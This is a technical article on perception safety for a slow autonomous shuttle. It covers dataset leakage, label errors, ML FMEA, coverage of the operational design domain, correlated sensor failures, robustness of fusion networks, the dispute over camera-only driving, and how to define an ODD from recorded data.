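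Software can help find label errors by flagging places where a detector and the labels disagree. On KITTI, a person who reviewed every disagreement would find nearly all the known errors, but fewer than 2% of the disagreements would be real errors. In the 2026 study, three specialised methods for shortening the list did worse than starting with the detector's most confident detections. Even this simple method found only 62% of KITTI's errors at its best setting. The earlier study, which covered only pedestrians, reported that the best methods missed up to 66% of errors.

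### Tests in places that the model already knows

A shuttle travelling at 5 metres per second, with a camera that takes ten pictures a second, moves half a metre between frames. So if developers assign frames to the training and test sets at random, most test images will have a near-copy in the training set. This overlap, which engineers call leakage, means a network can score well on the test by memorising training images.

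*Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets* (2023) reports that in one aerial mapping dataset, 93% of the 60,317 validation images, which developers use to check a model, were also in the training set. Several published methods had learnt those images so thoroughly that they reproduced the annotators' mistakes.

Keeping each drive entirely in either the training set or the test set removes near-copies between them, but a training drive and a test drive can still pass the same building. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) showed that networks which draw a road map from sensor data did much worse when they were trained and tested in separate places. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, looked for the same effect in end-to-end driving models. In NAVSIM, a standard benchmark for such models, 89.6% of test scenes lie within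 4 metres of a training scene.

They split the data again so that almost no test location appeared in the training data, and trained each model once on the original split and once on the new one. They then compared the two versions of each model on 7,941 scenes that neither had seen. The driving score runs from 0 to 100 and depends partly on staying on the road, avoiding collisions and making progress.

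| Model | Input | Original division | Separate places |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | Camera and lidar | 87.5 | 81.4 |
| Latent TransFuser | Cameras | 81.0 | 77.2 |
| DrivoR | Cameras | 93.2 | 89.7 |
| Ego-MLP | The car's own motion only | 64.3 | 62.8 |

Ego-MLP has no sensors and cannot recognise a place, so its loss of 1.5 points is a rough estimate of the effect of changing the training data alone. The other models lost between 3.4 and 6.1 points. For DiffusionDrive, the gap was 6.9 points where one of the original training drives had passed the same spot in the same direction, and 0.7 points elsewhere. Much of the loss came from complete failures. The share of scenes in which DiffusionDrive scored zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6%.

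The models' predicted maps are even clearer evidence of memorization. The original version of DiffusionDrive mapped roads hidden from its sensors almost as accurately as visible ones, which it could hardly have done without memorizing them. The version trained on places separate from the test locations was noticeably worse at mapping hidden roads.

An ordinary benchmark comparison would have hidden most of this. When Poh and colleagues tested each version on its own test set, Latent TransFuser lost only 0.3 points and Ego-MLP gained 2.3, because the two test sets differed in difficulty.

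Findings differ on how far the result extends. An earlier study removed Pittsburgh from the training data and found no drop for DrivoR on a benchmark that partly uses computer-generated views. Poh and colleagues repeated the removal with DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser on recorded scenes. Both models lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities. The two studies used different models and kinds of test, so their results can both be right. Ego-MLP also lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh, which suggests that part of the drop is unrelated to recognising streets.

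If a shuttle only circles one hospital campus, it could be useful for its network to memorise some of the place, and a test on familiar roads is a fair test of normal service. That test becomes misleading when the operator buys a second shuttle for another hospital, or when builders move the kerb and the network continues to predict the old one.

### Other sensors and later years

Training data can also come from the wrong vehicle. A robotaxi's roof camera films pedestrians from a different height than the shuttle's, and its recordings may contain few people within arm's reach of the bumper. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have begun to publish separate datasets for slow driverless vehicles and heavy trucks, because standard car datasets don't cover what these vehicles need to see nearby or far away.

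The same model of sensor may produce different data after a firmware update. Abrecht and colleagues call such differences domain mismatch, and include changes in image processing as well as in hardware. A network trained on images from an old camera learns patterns specific to that camera, such as its colours or noise. If the test images also come from the old camera, the score stays high even if the network performs worse on the new one. Training on data from several cameras can make the network less dependent on any one of them, but the test set still needs images from the camera on the vehicle.

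Distribution shift over time can also make a dataset a point of failure. Clothing changes with the seasons and fashion, new kinds of vehicle appear, and the sensor ages. Because a stored test set stays the same, the same network will get the same score on it every year, and only new recordings can reveal the decline in its performance.

Many companies try to keep up by using what they call a data flywheel. As Abbaspour and colleagues describe it, software picks out probable mistakes from vehicles in service, annotators correct the labels, and developers retrain the network and send it back to the vehicles. The loop works for mistakes that somebody or something notices. If the shuttle fails to detect a person on the pavement and drives past without incident, the recording looks like one of an empty pavement, so the software may not select it.

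### Torc's failure analysis of the training pipeline

An ordinary FMEA lists hardware parts. In 2025, the driverless-truck company Torc published a version for the process that produces a trained model, which Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, in *Introducing The ML FMEA*, adapted from the process FMEA that factories use. It divides the work into eleven steps:

1. Decide which data to request
2. Record the data
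3. Import it into storage
4. Check its quality
5. Clean and convert it
6. Train the model
7. Adjust the model's settings
8. Examine its performance and errors
9. Put it into service
10. Confirm that it works on unseen data
11. Learn from how it performs in use

For each step, the template already lists failure modes, possible causes and a best practice that might prevent them. Guide words such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little" help the team look for others. The team then adds the effect on the vehicle and rates how severe the effect is, how often the cause occurs, and how hard the failure is to detect. Multiplying the ratings gives a risk priority number, and the rows with the highest numbers need attention first.

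A row for the shuttle could look like this. The failure and the best practice follow Torc's text on data collection. The details are invented, as are the ratings, which use the usual scale from 1 to 10.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pipeline step | 2. Record the data |
| Guide word | Too little |
| Failure mode | The recordings contain too few wheelchair users |
| Cause | The team recorded on the main road, but most wheelchair users cross near the rehabilitation clinic |
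| Effect on the vehicle | The detector finds wheelchair users late or never, and the shuttle may hit one |
| Current best practice | Collect diverse and representative scenes, including rare events |
| Severity × occurrence × detection | 10 × 6 × 8 = 480 |
| Recommended action | Record at the clinic entrance, and report recall for wheelchair users separately |
| Owner | Data collection manager |

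The extra recordings might reduce the occurrence rating to 3, and the separate score might reduce the detection rating to 3. The number would then be 90. Severity stays at 10 because better data makes a collision less likely but doesn't reduce the harm it would cause.

Torc's analysis follows the order in which people do the work. The catalogue by Abrecht and colleagues groups fourteen "safety concerns" by their source: the open world, the data, the nature of neural networks, and the way developers evaluate them. A team could compare its FMEA with the catalogue to find gaps. The table makes this comparison for the concerns about data and changing conditions.

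| Safety concern | Where Torc's pipeline covers it |
|---|---|
| Insufficient coverage of the ODD | Steps 1 and 2: the team requests or collects too little |
| Biased data | Step 1: the team gives priority to the wrong requests |
| Leakage | Step 10: the test set is not independent |
| Domain mismatch | Steps 3 and 4: data formats, firmware or calibration differ. Step 10: the test set is unrepresentative |
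| Distribution shift over time | Steps 2 and 3: the data arrives too late. Step 11: nobody notices the decline |
| Poor labels | No separate step; cleaning up labels appears only as an example in step 5 |

The gap in the last row is serious, given how many labels are missing from well-known datasets. *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) has since added a step for creating labels and an initial step for defining the problem and analysing hazards. It also introduces new rating criteria, because the traditional ones proved ambiguous for machine learning.

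Some of the original pairs of failure and remedy don't fit well either, so the template works better as a list of questions than as a list of solutions. It lists tuning the settings as the remedy for a badly chosen algorithm, and documenting the changes as the remedy for inadequate data preparation. Documentation helps a team find such a mistake later but doesn't prevent it.

### How teams specify and measure coverage

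"Collect diverse data" is hard to verify until somebody defines the situations that the data should contain. Situation coverage is one way to do this. Engineers choose the attributes that matter, divide each into a few values, and list the combinations. They can then count how many of the combinations appear in the data. If attribute $i$ has $v_i$ values, the number of combinations is

$$N = v_1 \times v_2 \times \dots \times v_k$$

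Suppose the shuttle's ODD has five kinds of weather, four levels of light, six kinds of location, five kinds of pedestrian, three degrees of occlusion and three distance ranges. That makes 5,400 combinations. Adding one more attribute, the state of the camera lens, with four values, raises the total to 21,600. The amount of data grows at most in proportion to recording time, so a team would have to record for at least four times as long to keep the same average amount of data per combination.

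Collecting examples of every combination of conditions takes longer when some combinations are rarer than others. Suppose one pedestrian in 200 uses a wheelchair, it rains 10% of the time, 5% of driving happens at dusk, and 10% of pedestrians are half hidden. If these are independent, one in 400,000 pedestrian encounters involves a half-hidden wheelchair user in the rain at dusk. A shuttle that meets 1,000 pedestrians a day would record one every 400 days on average, and supporting a safety claim normally requires many independent recordings.

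Engineers can reduce the task by covering every pair of values instead of every full combination. The six original attributes have only 278 pairs, and adding the seventh raises this to 382. One recording covers many pairs. But a dataset could contain every pair and still lack a combination of three values, such as a wheelchair user in the rain at dusk.

In *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025), Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues apply the idea to damaged or degraded cameras. They sort 22 factors, such as scratches, vibration and low light, into five groups and give each factor two or three states. They list the combinations within each group and remove those that make no sense. Each remaining combination becomes part of a requirement. For example, a car 50 metres from a crossing must correctly locate the pedestrians on or near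 the crossing under that combination.

The five groups have 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 combinations. A team that examined one group at a time would have 252 rows to examine, but one that also wanted every combination across the groups would have about 80.6 million. Removing impossible combinations helped surprisingly little, cutting one group from 144 to 108 and leaving the other four unchanged. Shahbeigi and colleagues present the method as a proposal and leave the choice of the most critical combinations to future work.

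A formal ODD can also guide the selection of existing data. Rabe, in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, represents the ODD as a set of scenarios. Each scenario combines the possible motion of the vehicle, the possible motion of others around it, and a description of the environment. Logical rules exclude implausible scenarios, such as crossing traffic on a motorway. The method then assigns to each scenario $s$ the data points $D(s)$ that show it, and this allows three checks:

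- Completeness: does every scenario have at least some data?
- Sufficient support: does $D(s)$ contain at least the required number of data points?
- Distribution: do the scenarios appear in proportions that represent the ODD without bias?

The process starts with a description of the ODD in ordinary language. The team breaks it down into dimensions such as road type and weather, writes the formal version, and compares the dataset with it. Finally, the team removes data the ODD doesn't require and collects what is missing. Rabe expects this to shrink datasets considerably without reducing performance, but the planned tests on KITTI and two other datasets have not been run yet. Removing data is risky because the network may learn something useful from scenes outside the ODD.

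All these measures count only the attributes someone thought to include. Abrecht and colleagues argue that nobody can specify the world down to the texture of every coat, and recommend recording in varied real conditions so that the data includes details no one listed. A coverage table can show that the shuttle has no recordings of rain at dusk, but it can't show that recordings of reflective clothing are also missing unless it has a column for them.

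### Pretrained networks, machine labels and synthetic images

Many developers start with a network that somebody else has trained on a very large collection of images and adapt it with their own data. The original collection becomes a dependency, although the shuttle's team may know little about it. It may contain few wheelchair users or include the team's test images, which would be leakage. If the networks for two sensors both learnt from it, it is also a shared dependency. Abrecht and colleagues include this pretraining among the design decisions that developers need to justify with evidence, but Schmitt and colleagues do not mention it in any of the failures they list under model training.

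Pretrained models can also label the data. In *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection*, Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues (2025) used such models to label four datasets, then trained smaller detectors on those labels. They estimate that labelling the 70,000 training images in BDD, a driving dataset, would take people about 2,500 hours or cost about $46,000 through a labelling service. The models labelled them in less than 20 minutes for 29 cents.

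The labelling models were much less reliable on driving images than on everyday photographs. On a scale where 1 means full agreement with human labels, the best result was 0.785 for a set of everyday photographs and 0.499 for BDD, a driving dataset. Griffin and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' training data, which doesn't represent the view from a car.

Rare classes add to the difficulty. The best result fell to 0.215 on LVIS, a dataset with 1,203 classes, and Griffin and colleagues say that rare objects such as car batteries are particularly hard to label completely. If a labelling model left out wheelchair users, the shuttle's team could see the gap only in a test set that people had labelled. If the same model also labelled the test images, it would probably leave out many of the same people, and the detector would lose few points for missing them.

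Raising the labelling model's confidence threshold reduces false labels but leaves more objects unlabelled. In *Learning to Detect Objects from Multi-Agent LiDAR Scans without Manual Labels* (2025), a lidar detector's labels, before any clean-up, were 92% correct at a strict threshold but covered only 14% of the objects. At a loose threshold, they covered 48% of the objects, but only 10% of the labels were correct. Unless a team pays for human checks, it must therefore choose between training the network on data that omits many people and training it on data that labels people who aren't there.

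Synthetic images avoid the labelling problem, since the simulator records where it places every object. They can also fill rare combinations in a coverage table. Abbaspour and colleagues mention Adver-City, a simulated dataset that recreates dangerous road layouts from accident reports and adds glare and heavy fog. But good results in simulated conditions may not carry over to real ones, as Mohamed and Huang found with fog.

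Synthetic images make a coverage table harder to interpret. If the shuttle's team simulates 500 wheelchair users in the rain at dusk, that cell of the table looks full even if the camera has never recorded a wheelchair user in those conditions. Counting real and synthetic images separately would reveal the gap, and a test set of real images would show whether the synthetic ones had helped.

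## Do several sensors protect against a shared cause?

The shuttle carries a camera, a lidar and a radar so that one of them can find a pedestrian whom the others miss. The simplified fault tree multiplied their miss rates, which is valid only if the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by the camera makes a miss by the lidar no more likely. A common cause breaks that assumption, because it makes several channels fail together. (A channel is a sensor plus the software that turns its data into detections.)

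Some of the shuttle's common causes are physical, and others enter during development.

| Common cause | How it affects several channels | What could separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Fog weakens the camera's contrast and the lidar's echoes | A sensor whose signal passes through fog, such as radar |
| Power | One failed converter switches off the camera and the lidar | Separate power supplies |
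| Mounting | A knock to the roof rack turns both sensors by the same angle | Separate mounts |
| Clock | A faulty master clock puts the wrong time on every measurement | A second clock for comparison |
| Calibration | A badly measured target in the workshop shifts every sensor calibrated with it | A second calibration method |
| Training data | Both detectors learnt from drives that met no wheelchair users | Recordings from different places |
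| Labels | Annotators label the point cloud, and software copies their boxes, omissions included, to the images | Separate labelling for each sensor |
| Fusion network | One network merges all the data, so nothing checks its mistakes | A separate channel that can trigger the brakes |

A bent roof rack is particularly hard to detect because the camera and lidar mounted on it still agree, so comparing them shows no error. Only a comparison with something not mounted on the rack, such as the map, would reveal the error.

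Possenti and colleagues point out that fusion relies on sensors degrading independently, and that software, calibration and synergistic faults undermine that independence. They also note that fusion can mask a fault without identifying the faulty sensor. The shuttle might therefore run for weeks on one good channel before anyone noticed, with no backup if a second fault occurred.

### Two channels in fog

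Suppose that two channels each miss a pedestrian with probability 0.0001 in clear weather and 0.1 in fog, and that it is foggy 1% of the time. Within each kind of weather, the misses are independent. Each channel then has an overall miss rate of

$$0.99\times0.0001+0.01\times0.1\approx0.0011$$

An engineer who knew only this figure might square it and expect both channels to miss about 1.2 pedestrians in a million. The true joint miss rate is

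$$0.99\times0.0001^2+0.01\times0.1^2\approx0.0001$$

The sensors' joint miss rate is 1 in 10,000, roughly 80 times the rate found by multiplying their separate miss rates. Almost all joint misses happen in fog, so better detection in clear weather, where most test driving takes place, would hardly change the joint rate.

Adding a third channel with the same weakness would cut the joint miss rate tenfold, to about 1 in 100,000, whereas multiplying the overall rates would predict a 900-fold reduction. Replacing one of the two channels with a sensor that fog doesn't affect would work better. If the new sensor missed 0.11% of pedestrians whatever the weather, its overall miss rate would be the same as that of the channel it replaced, but the joint rate would drop to the 1.2 in a million that the engineer had hoped for.

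### How much test driving does redundancy save?

Redundancy could also make safety easier to demonstrate. If errors are independent, the system can meet a strict target even with fairly unreliable sensors, so a short test of each sensor would be enough. Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017) worked out how much dependent errors reduce this advantage in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*.

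Their method treats a sensor's true error rate as unknown and describes it with a probability distribution. Before the test, the distribution expresses near-total ignorance. The testers then drive for a time $t$, count the safety-relevant errors and update the distribution with Bayes' theorem. They want a 95% probability that the true rate is below a target $\lambda$. If the drive produces no errors at all, the time they need is

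$$t \approx \frac{1.92}{\lambda}$$

For a target of one error in 10 million hours, this comes to 19.2 million hours, or about 2,200 years of continuous driving. If the sensor made a single error during the drive, it would not yet have met the target.

Berk and colleagues also note that a low sun can cause errors in many consecutive measurements from one sensor, so analysts can count a run of errors as one event. The sensor's error rate also changes with the weather, so the vehicle's test drive has to contain sun, rain, snow and cloud in the proportions found in the region where it will operate.

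They then consider three identical sensors that vote. The system makes an error when at least two sensors make one in the same measurement cycle, which lasts a twentieth of a second. The correlation between the sensors' errors is close to the probability that one sensor is wrong given that another is wrong. The table shows how much driving each sensor needs for the system to meet the same target. The third row applies their model to the correlation in the fog example.

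| Correlation between errors | Error-free test driving |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 40 hours |
| 0.0001 | About 5,900 hours |
| 0.09 (fog example) | About 4.6 million hours |
| 1 (fully dependent) | 19.2 million hours |

Tiny correlations between sensors' errors matter because independent errors almost never occur in the same twentieth of a second. If each sensor makes one error in 10 million hours, a correlation of 0.00001 makes joint errors about seven million times more frequent than if the errors were independent.

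The 40-hour figure is therefore of little use unless somebody can show that the correlation is practically zero. Berk and colleagues expect this to take a lot of additional driving. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) calculated that, for two redundant networks, it takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. Redundancy may still make the vehicle safer, but it doesn't much reduce the data needed to prove that the vehicle is safe.

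The model also simplifies real fusion by using a majority vote, identical sensors and a single error rate for both missed and false detections. Berk and colleagues think modern fusion would outperform a vote, which would make their results conservative. That may be true for random errors, but a fusion network can also add its own errors.

Testing in the suspected conditions is more efficient than waiting for them to occur. In the fog example, 1,000 encounters with pedestrians in fog would produce about ten joint misses, the same number as 100,000 encounters in ordinary driving. This works only for common causes that somebody has already thought of.

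### Do separately trained networks make separate mistakes?

Gottschalk and colleagues give an approximate formula for two channels that each fail with probability $p$ and whose errors have correlation $\rho$:

$$p_{\text{both}} \approx \rho\,p + p^2$$

The second term is the usual product. The first is larger whenever $\rho$ exceeds $p$, which is very small for a good detector. In the fog example, the first term accounts for about 99% of the joint misses.

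To see what correlations are realistic, they trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters. The errors of two networks trained on the same images had a correlation of 0.71. Training each network on a different half of the images lowered it to 0.58, while using different architectures had almost no effect. Results for small colour photographs were similar. The researchers also trained networks to avoid each other's mistakes. The most extreme setting reduced the correlation to below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%.

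Giving each network a different view helped much more. When five networks were given views of three-dimensional digits from different angles, the average correlation between their errors was about 0.25. These are all toy problems, and none involves a camera and a lidar, whose errors may well be less correlated. But a supplier who describes a second network for the same camera as independently developed should have to show how often both networks are wrong on the same inputs.

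*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, makes the optimistic case. It requires the joint error rate to be at most $c$ times the product of the separate error rates, for some modest $c$, which is a weaker condition than full independence. Sensors that rely on different physics might satisfy it, since bad weather impairs cameras while stray metal objects cause radar errors. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but the paper expects it to cause different errors, with cameras missing objects and lidar detecting ones that aren't there.

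Using several sensors only partly protects against a shared cause. Fog shortens the range of both sensors, so they can miss the same distant pedestrian. In the fog example, $c$ is about 83.

### When a fusion network loses a sensor

Sensors that work on different physical principles still share a cause of failure if one network merges their data. BEVFusion converts camera and lidar data into a shared view from above and then processes the two together. *SB-BEVFusion* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) compares BEVFusion with two designs that are more robust, testing them on the nuScenes dataset with and without each sensor. The scores are mean average precision, out of 100.

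| Network | Both sensors | Lidar only | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 66.9 | 56.4 | 1.1 |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 58.2 | 35.0 |
| SB-BEVFusion | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.0 |

BEVFusion loses about a sixth of its score without cameras, but finds almost nothing without lidar. The images still contain plenty of information, since a camera-only version of BEVFusion scores 35.6, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*. The fusion network probably fails without lidar because it always had lidar data in training, so an empty lidar input is a severe distribution shift.

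SB-BEVFusion avoids some of this through its design and training. It averages the two sensors' features when both are available and uses the remaining sensor's features alone when one is missing. Its training mixes examples with both sensors, only lidar and only cameras. *MambaFusion* (2026) describes a network that was also trained with missing sensors. It keeps 85.2% of its mean average precision without cameras and 67.3% without lidar. These scores measure detection, not driving, although the paper describes the result as preserving "essential safety margins".

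Some designs cannot run if they lose one sensor. TransFusion first looks for candidate objects in the lidar data, so *CrossRay3D* (2025) counts it as failing without lidar. The same paper reports that SparseFusion stops working if either sensor is missing.

Published figures for BEVFusion's performance without lidar differ a lot. Its nuScenes detection score, which also takes into account errors in position, size and speed, falls by 85% in Essl and colleagues' test and by 50.1% in *LiteFusion* (2025). The gap may be because two different networks share the name BEVFusion. *LiteFusion*'s own network relies less on lidar because it uses lidar only to assist a camera detector.

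Partial losses are much less damaging. When researchers removed 90% of the lidar points at random, the lidar-only version of BEVFusion scored 34.1. The fused version, with clean camera input, scored 50.1, well above what either sensor achieved alone.

Wrong data is harder to handle than missing data. SB-BEVFusion has a nuScenes detection score of 69.6 with correct lidar data and no cameras. It scores 44.1 when both sensors are present but badly misaligned, and 47.1 when there is a large time offset between them. BEVFusion scores about the same, at 42.4 and 46.8, so training with missing sensors gave hardly any protection against wrong data. The strongest fog in the benchmark lowered both networks' scores to about 35.

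*SARFusion* (2026) tries to choose the best source for each object, whether the camera, the lidar or both. It bases the choice on an estimate of how reliable the sensors are in the scene as a whole and on evidence from around the object. This could help when mud hides one pedestrian but not others from the lidar. But a single network makes all these choices, so a mistake in choosing is itself a common cause.

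A more radical solution is to build separate sensing systems, each good enough to drive the car. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) favours this, arguing that sensors fused into one channel provide redundancy without independence because the system was designed to need all of them. For the shuttle, one system could use the camera and the other the lidar and radar.

Without fusion, each channel would be less accurate, and the camera channel in particular would have to become much better than BEVFusion's camera-only version. The shuttle would also need a rule for what to do when the channels' outputs conflict.

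### The dispute over camera-only driving

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and doesn't fit lidar to its production cars. Waymo's sixth-generation robotaxi has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, according to DonanımHaber's *Elon Musk'tan robotaksi itirafı*, an October 2026 article in Turkish. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has given several reasons for relying on cameras.

One objection to adding sensors is that they can conflict. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes a post in which Musk wrote that vision had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio. In 2025, he argued that conflicts between sensors could make cars with lidar and radar less safe.

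If the shuttle brakes whenever either of two channels reports a pedestrian, it misses few people but also brakes for both channels' ghosts. Requiring both channels to agree reduces braking for ghosts, but the shuttle then misses everyone whom either channel misses. In the fog example, requiring agreement raises the miss rate from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 480, which is worse than the rate of about 1 in 910 for one channel alone. If a radar produced many ghosts, designers might require agreement to avoid braking for them, and the shuttle could then be safer without the radar.

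The experiments also support part of Musk's argument, since misaligned or late data can make two sensors worse than one. But engineers can often fix such conflicts without removing a sensor. Zoox, for example, addressed late camera images by changing the training data. With accurate data, the fused version of BEVFusion scores 68.5, compared with 64.7 for lidar alone and 35.6 for cameras alone. The evidence therefore favours better fusion, or separate channels, over removing the second sensor.

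Each extra sensor makes the car more expensive, uses power and computing time, and needs calibration, cleaning and eventually replacement, so it adds rows to the dependency table. A cheaper car with fewer sensors can sell in larger numbers, and a large fleet records rare events that a small one seldom does. How much the cost matters depends on sensor prices, which Berk and colleagues already expected in 2017 to fall, and making a car cheaper does not help it detect a pedestrian in fog.

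Musk's best-known argument is that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and neural networks should be enough. The strongest version treats human drivers as proof that visible light carries the information needed for driving, so any remaining weakness would be a software problem. In TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems* (August 2026), Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, concedes that cameras could roughly match human drivers. But people also crash in fog and at night, so matching them may not be good enough. A driver dazzled by a low sun can also squint or lower the visor, which a fixed camera cannot do.

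Cameras can be excellent on average and still all fail under the same low sun, and adding more doesn't help if they face the same way. This is a reason to add sensors that work on different physical principles. Darkness has little effect on lidar and radar, and Dolgov points out that they can keep working when something blocks a camera. Radar also gets through fog, and the K-Radar results are consistent with that.

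Tesla's experience suggests that darkness remains a problem. In October 2026, Musk said that detecting objects such as cats in low light was a main obstacle to running the company's robotaxis later at night. The Austin service first ran until midnight, then until 10 p.m., and now runs until 11 p.m. The US road-safety regulator is also investigating nine crashes of Teslas in poor visibility. But DonanımHaber notes that a cat ended up under a Waymo car despite all the car's sensors, so better sensing doesn't prevent every collision.

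None of this shows that a car with more types of sensor is automatically safer. If a car relied on BEVFusion and its lidar failed, it would detect far less than a car designed for cameras from the start. TechRadar cites crash rates for the two companies, but their software, routes and operating hours differ as well as their sensors. A fair comparison would run equally well-developed systems, with and without lidar and radar, on the same roads and in the same weather. The present evidence against relying on cameras alone is strong for fog, darkness and glare, but much weaker for a slow shuttle in clear daylight, where good cameras might well be enough.

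## Where do the conditions for safe operation end?

Good cameras might be enough for a slow shuttle in clear daylight, but someone has to decide when the light is too poor or the rain too heavy. Developers first set these limits when they write the operational design domain (ODD). They may then need hundreds of separate recordings for each condition to show that perception works throughout the ODD.

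### How experts write an ODD

ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), a standard for vehicles that drive themselves within limits, sorts the attributes of an operational design domain (ODD) into three groups. Scenery is everything that stays in place, such as roads, junctions and traffic lights. Environmental conditions include weather, airborne particles, light and the vehicle's data connection. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. For each attribute, developers state which values they include, which they exclude, and which they allow only under a further condition.

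Part of an ODD for the shuttle might look like this, with invented values.

| Attribute | Statement | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Campus roads with a speed limit of 20 km/h | Inclusion |
| Light | At least 500 lux | Inclusion |
| Rain | Up to 8 mm per hour | Inclusion |
| Snowfall | Any | Exclusion |
| Speed | At most 3 m/s when rain exceeds 4 mm per hour | Conditional |

ISO asks for objective boundaries, so "rain up to 8 mm per hour" is acceptable but "no heavy rain" is too vague. In April 2025, the standards association ASAM (2025) released OpenODD, a common data model for such rules. Software can read OpenODD files, which helps developers sort test scenarios, as ISO describes, into those inside the ODD, outside it and at its edge.

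Ranges for single attributes are fairly easy to write. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster et al., 2026) distinguishes these ranges, the taxonomy, from the ontology, which describes how the attributes affect one another. For example, a car's minimum turning circle depends on its speed. The paper describes some of these relationships, especially those involving the weather, as almost impossible to define in advance.

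ISO has a separate term, target operational domain, for the real conditions where the vehicle will work. The hospital campus gets snow whether or not the shuttle's ODD includes it. ISO also acknowledges that no practical ODD covers everything that can happen there, so the vehicle needs a fallback manoeuvre for leaving its ODD.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that European aviation guidance requires an operational domain and a separate ODD for the machine-learning component, but doesn't tell developers how to write them. The shuttle's team could make the same distinction. The shuttle as a whole might be able to use its radar to drive slowly through fog, while the ODD of its camera detector might end at a visibility of 200 metres.

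### Why the detector's limits lie elsewhere

An ODD made of separate ranges is a box that includes every combination of values within those ranges. The box in the table above includes 500 lux without rain and bright daylight with 8 mm of rain per hour, so it also includes 500 lux with 8 mm of rain per hour, where conditions are harder for the camera than in either of the other cases. A team that tested low light and heavy rain separately would not have tested this corner. A conditional statement could exclude it from the ODD, but only if someone knew it was a problem.

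The operational design domain (ODD) can also be too small. If it excludes all snowfall, the shuttle stays in its depot even on a day when a few flakes would hardly affect its sensors. Passengers miss a ride, but this error is less serious than making the ODD too large, which can lead to a pedestrian's death.

A detector rarely has a sharp boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. Its miss rate rises gradually as the light fades, and the point at which that rate becomes unacceptable depends on the pedestrian's clothing and distance and on how quickly the vehicle can stop. That point can move whenever developers retrain the network, even if the operational design domain (ODD) stays the same.

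Dividing an ODD into smaller parts makes the mismatch easier to find. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) mentions a car-industry approach that splits one into "micro-ODDs", each with its own limits on safety-relevant quantities and its own validation tests. Engineers can also use the test results to decide what data to record next. An interviewee in *Requirements and Software Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, by Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, described selecting more samples from whichever part of the ODD the model handled badly, such as night or snow.

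### Building an ODD from recorded data

Christensen and colleagues, who work at the German Aerospace Center, let the data draw the boundary instead. Their inputs are records of past operation, each a list of numbers such as altitude and speed, or for the shuttle perhaps rain rate and light level. Somebody has to confirm that these records belong in the ODD, and can add others that definitely don't. The researchers' software, autoSAFE, then works as follows:

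1. It sets aside some of the accepted records for calibration.
2. It merges accepted records that are too close together for the instruments to tell apart.
3. It centres a bell-shaped curve, called a kernel, on each remaining record.
4. It combines the kernels into an affinity score between 0 and 1 for every possible condition.
5. If an excluded record scores too high, it narrows the kernels responsible until the score falls below a chosen limit.
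6. It uses the records from step 1 to choose the score at which the ODD ends.

The kernel around record $x_i$ gives a condition $x$ the score

$$A_i(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_k\frac{(x_k-x_{ik})^2}{\sigma_{ik}^2}\right)$$

where $k$ runs over the attributes and $\sigma_{ik}$ is the kernel's width for attribute $k$. The score is 1 at the record itself and about 0.61 one width away. The combined score is

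$$A(x)=1-\prod_i\big(1-A_i(x)\big)$$

A condition one width away from two records therefore scores $1-0.39^2$, or about 0.85. The software derives the kernel widths from the typical gap between neighbouring records. Records in well-covered regions get kernels wide enough to bridge these gaps, while isolated records get narrow ones, so a single drive in fog adds very little to the ODD.

For step 6, suppose the shuttle's team can accept an ODD that wrongly excludes 10% of valid conditions, and the team has set aside 99 records. The software sorts the records' scores and sets the threshold at the tenth lowest. A new valid record then has at most a 10% chance of scoring below the threshold, if it comes from the same mix of conditions as the 99.

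A simpler method is to draw the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would form if stretched around all the records, but this fails when the valid conditions have a gap in the middle. On an artificial ODD made of two separate discs, the kernel method's region had an overlap of 0.855 with the true region, where 1 is a perfect match, and the convex hull had an overlap of 0.488. Established statistical methods for estimating where data is dense were slightly more accurate than the kernel method on most of the two-dimensional shapes. The kernel method's main advantages are that it always gives the same result for the same records, regardless of their order, and that developers can state its assumptions in a safety argument.

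Christensen and colleagues also tried the method on data for an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose ODD was already known. They used 622,110 records for the vertical part of the system and 385,925 for the horizontal part. More than 99% of the test points that the software placed inside the ODD belonged there. But it found only 59% of the points inside the ODD for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part, because the records included no data from large parts of the known ODD.

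Another test excluded all vertical records in which two aircraft were within 300 feet of each other in height and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach. The convex hull wrongly included 54.7% of the test points from this region, and the kernel method wrongly included 4.2%. When the software received records from the region as examples of what to exclude, the share it wrongly included fell to 0.55%.

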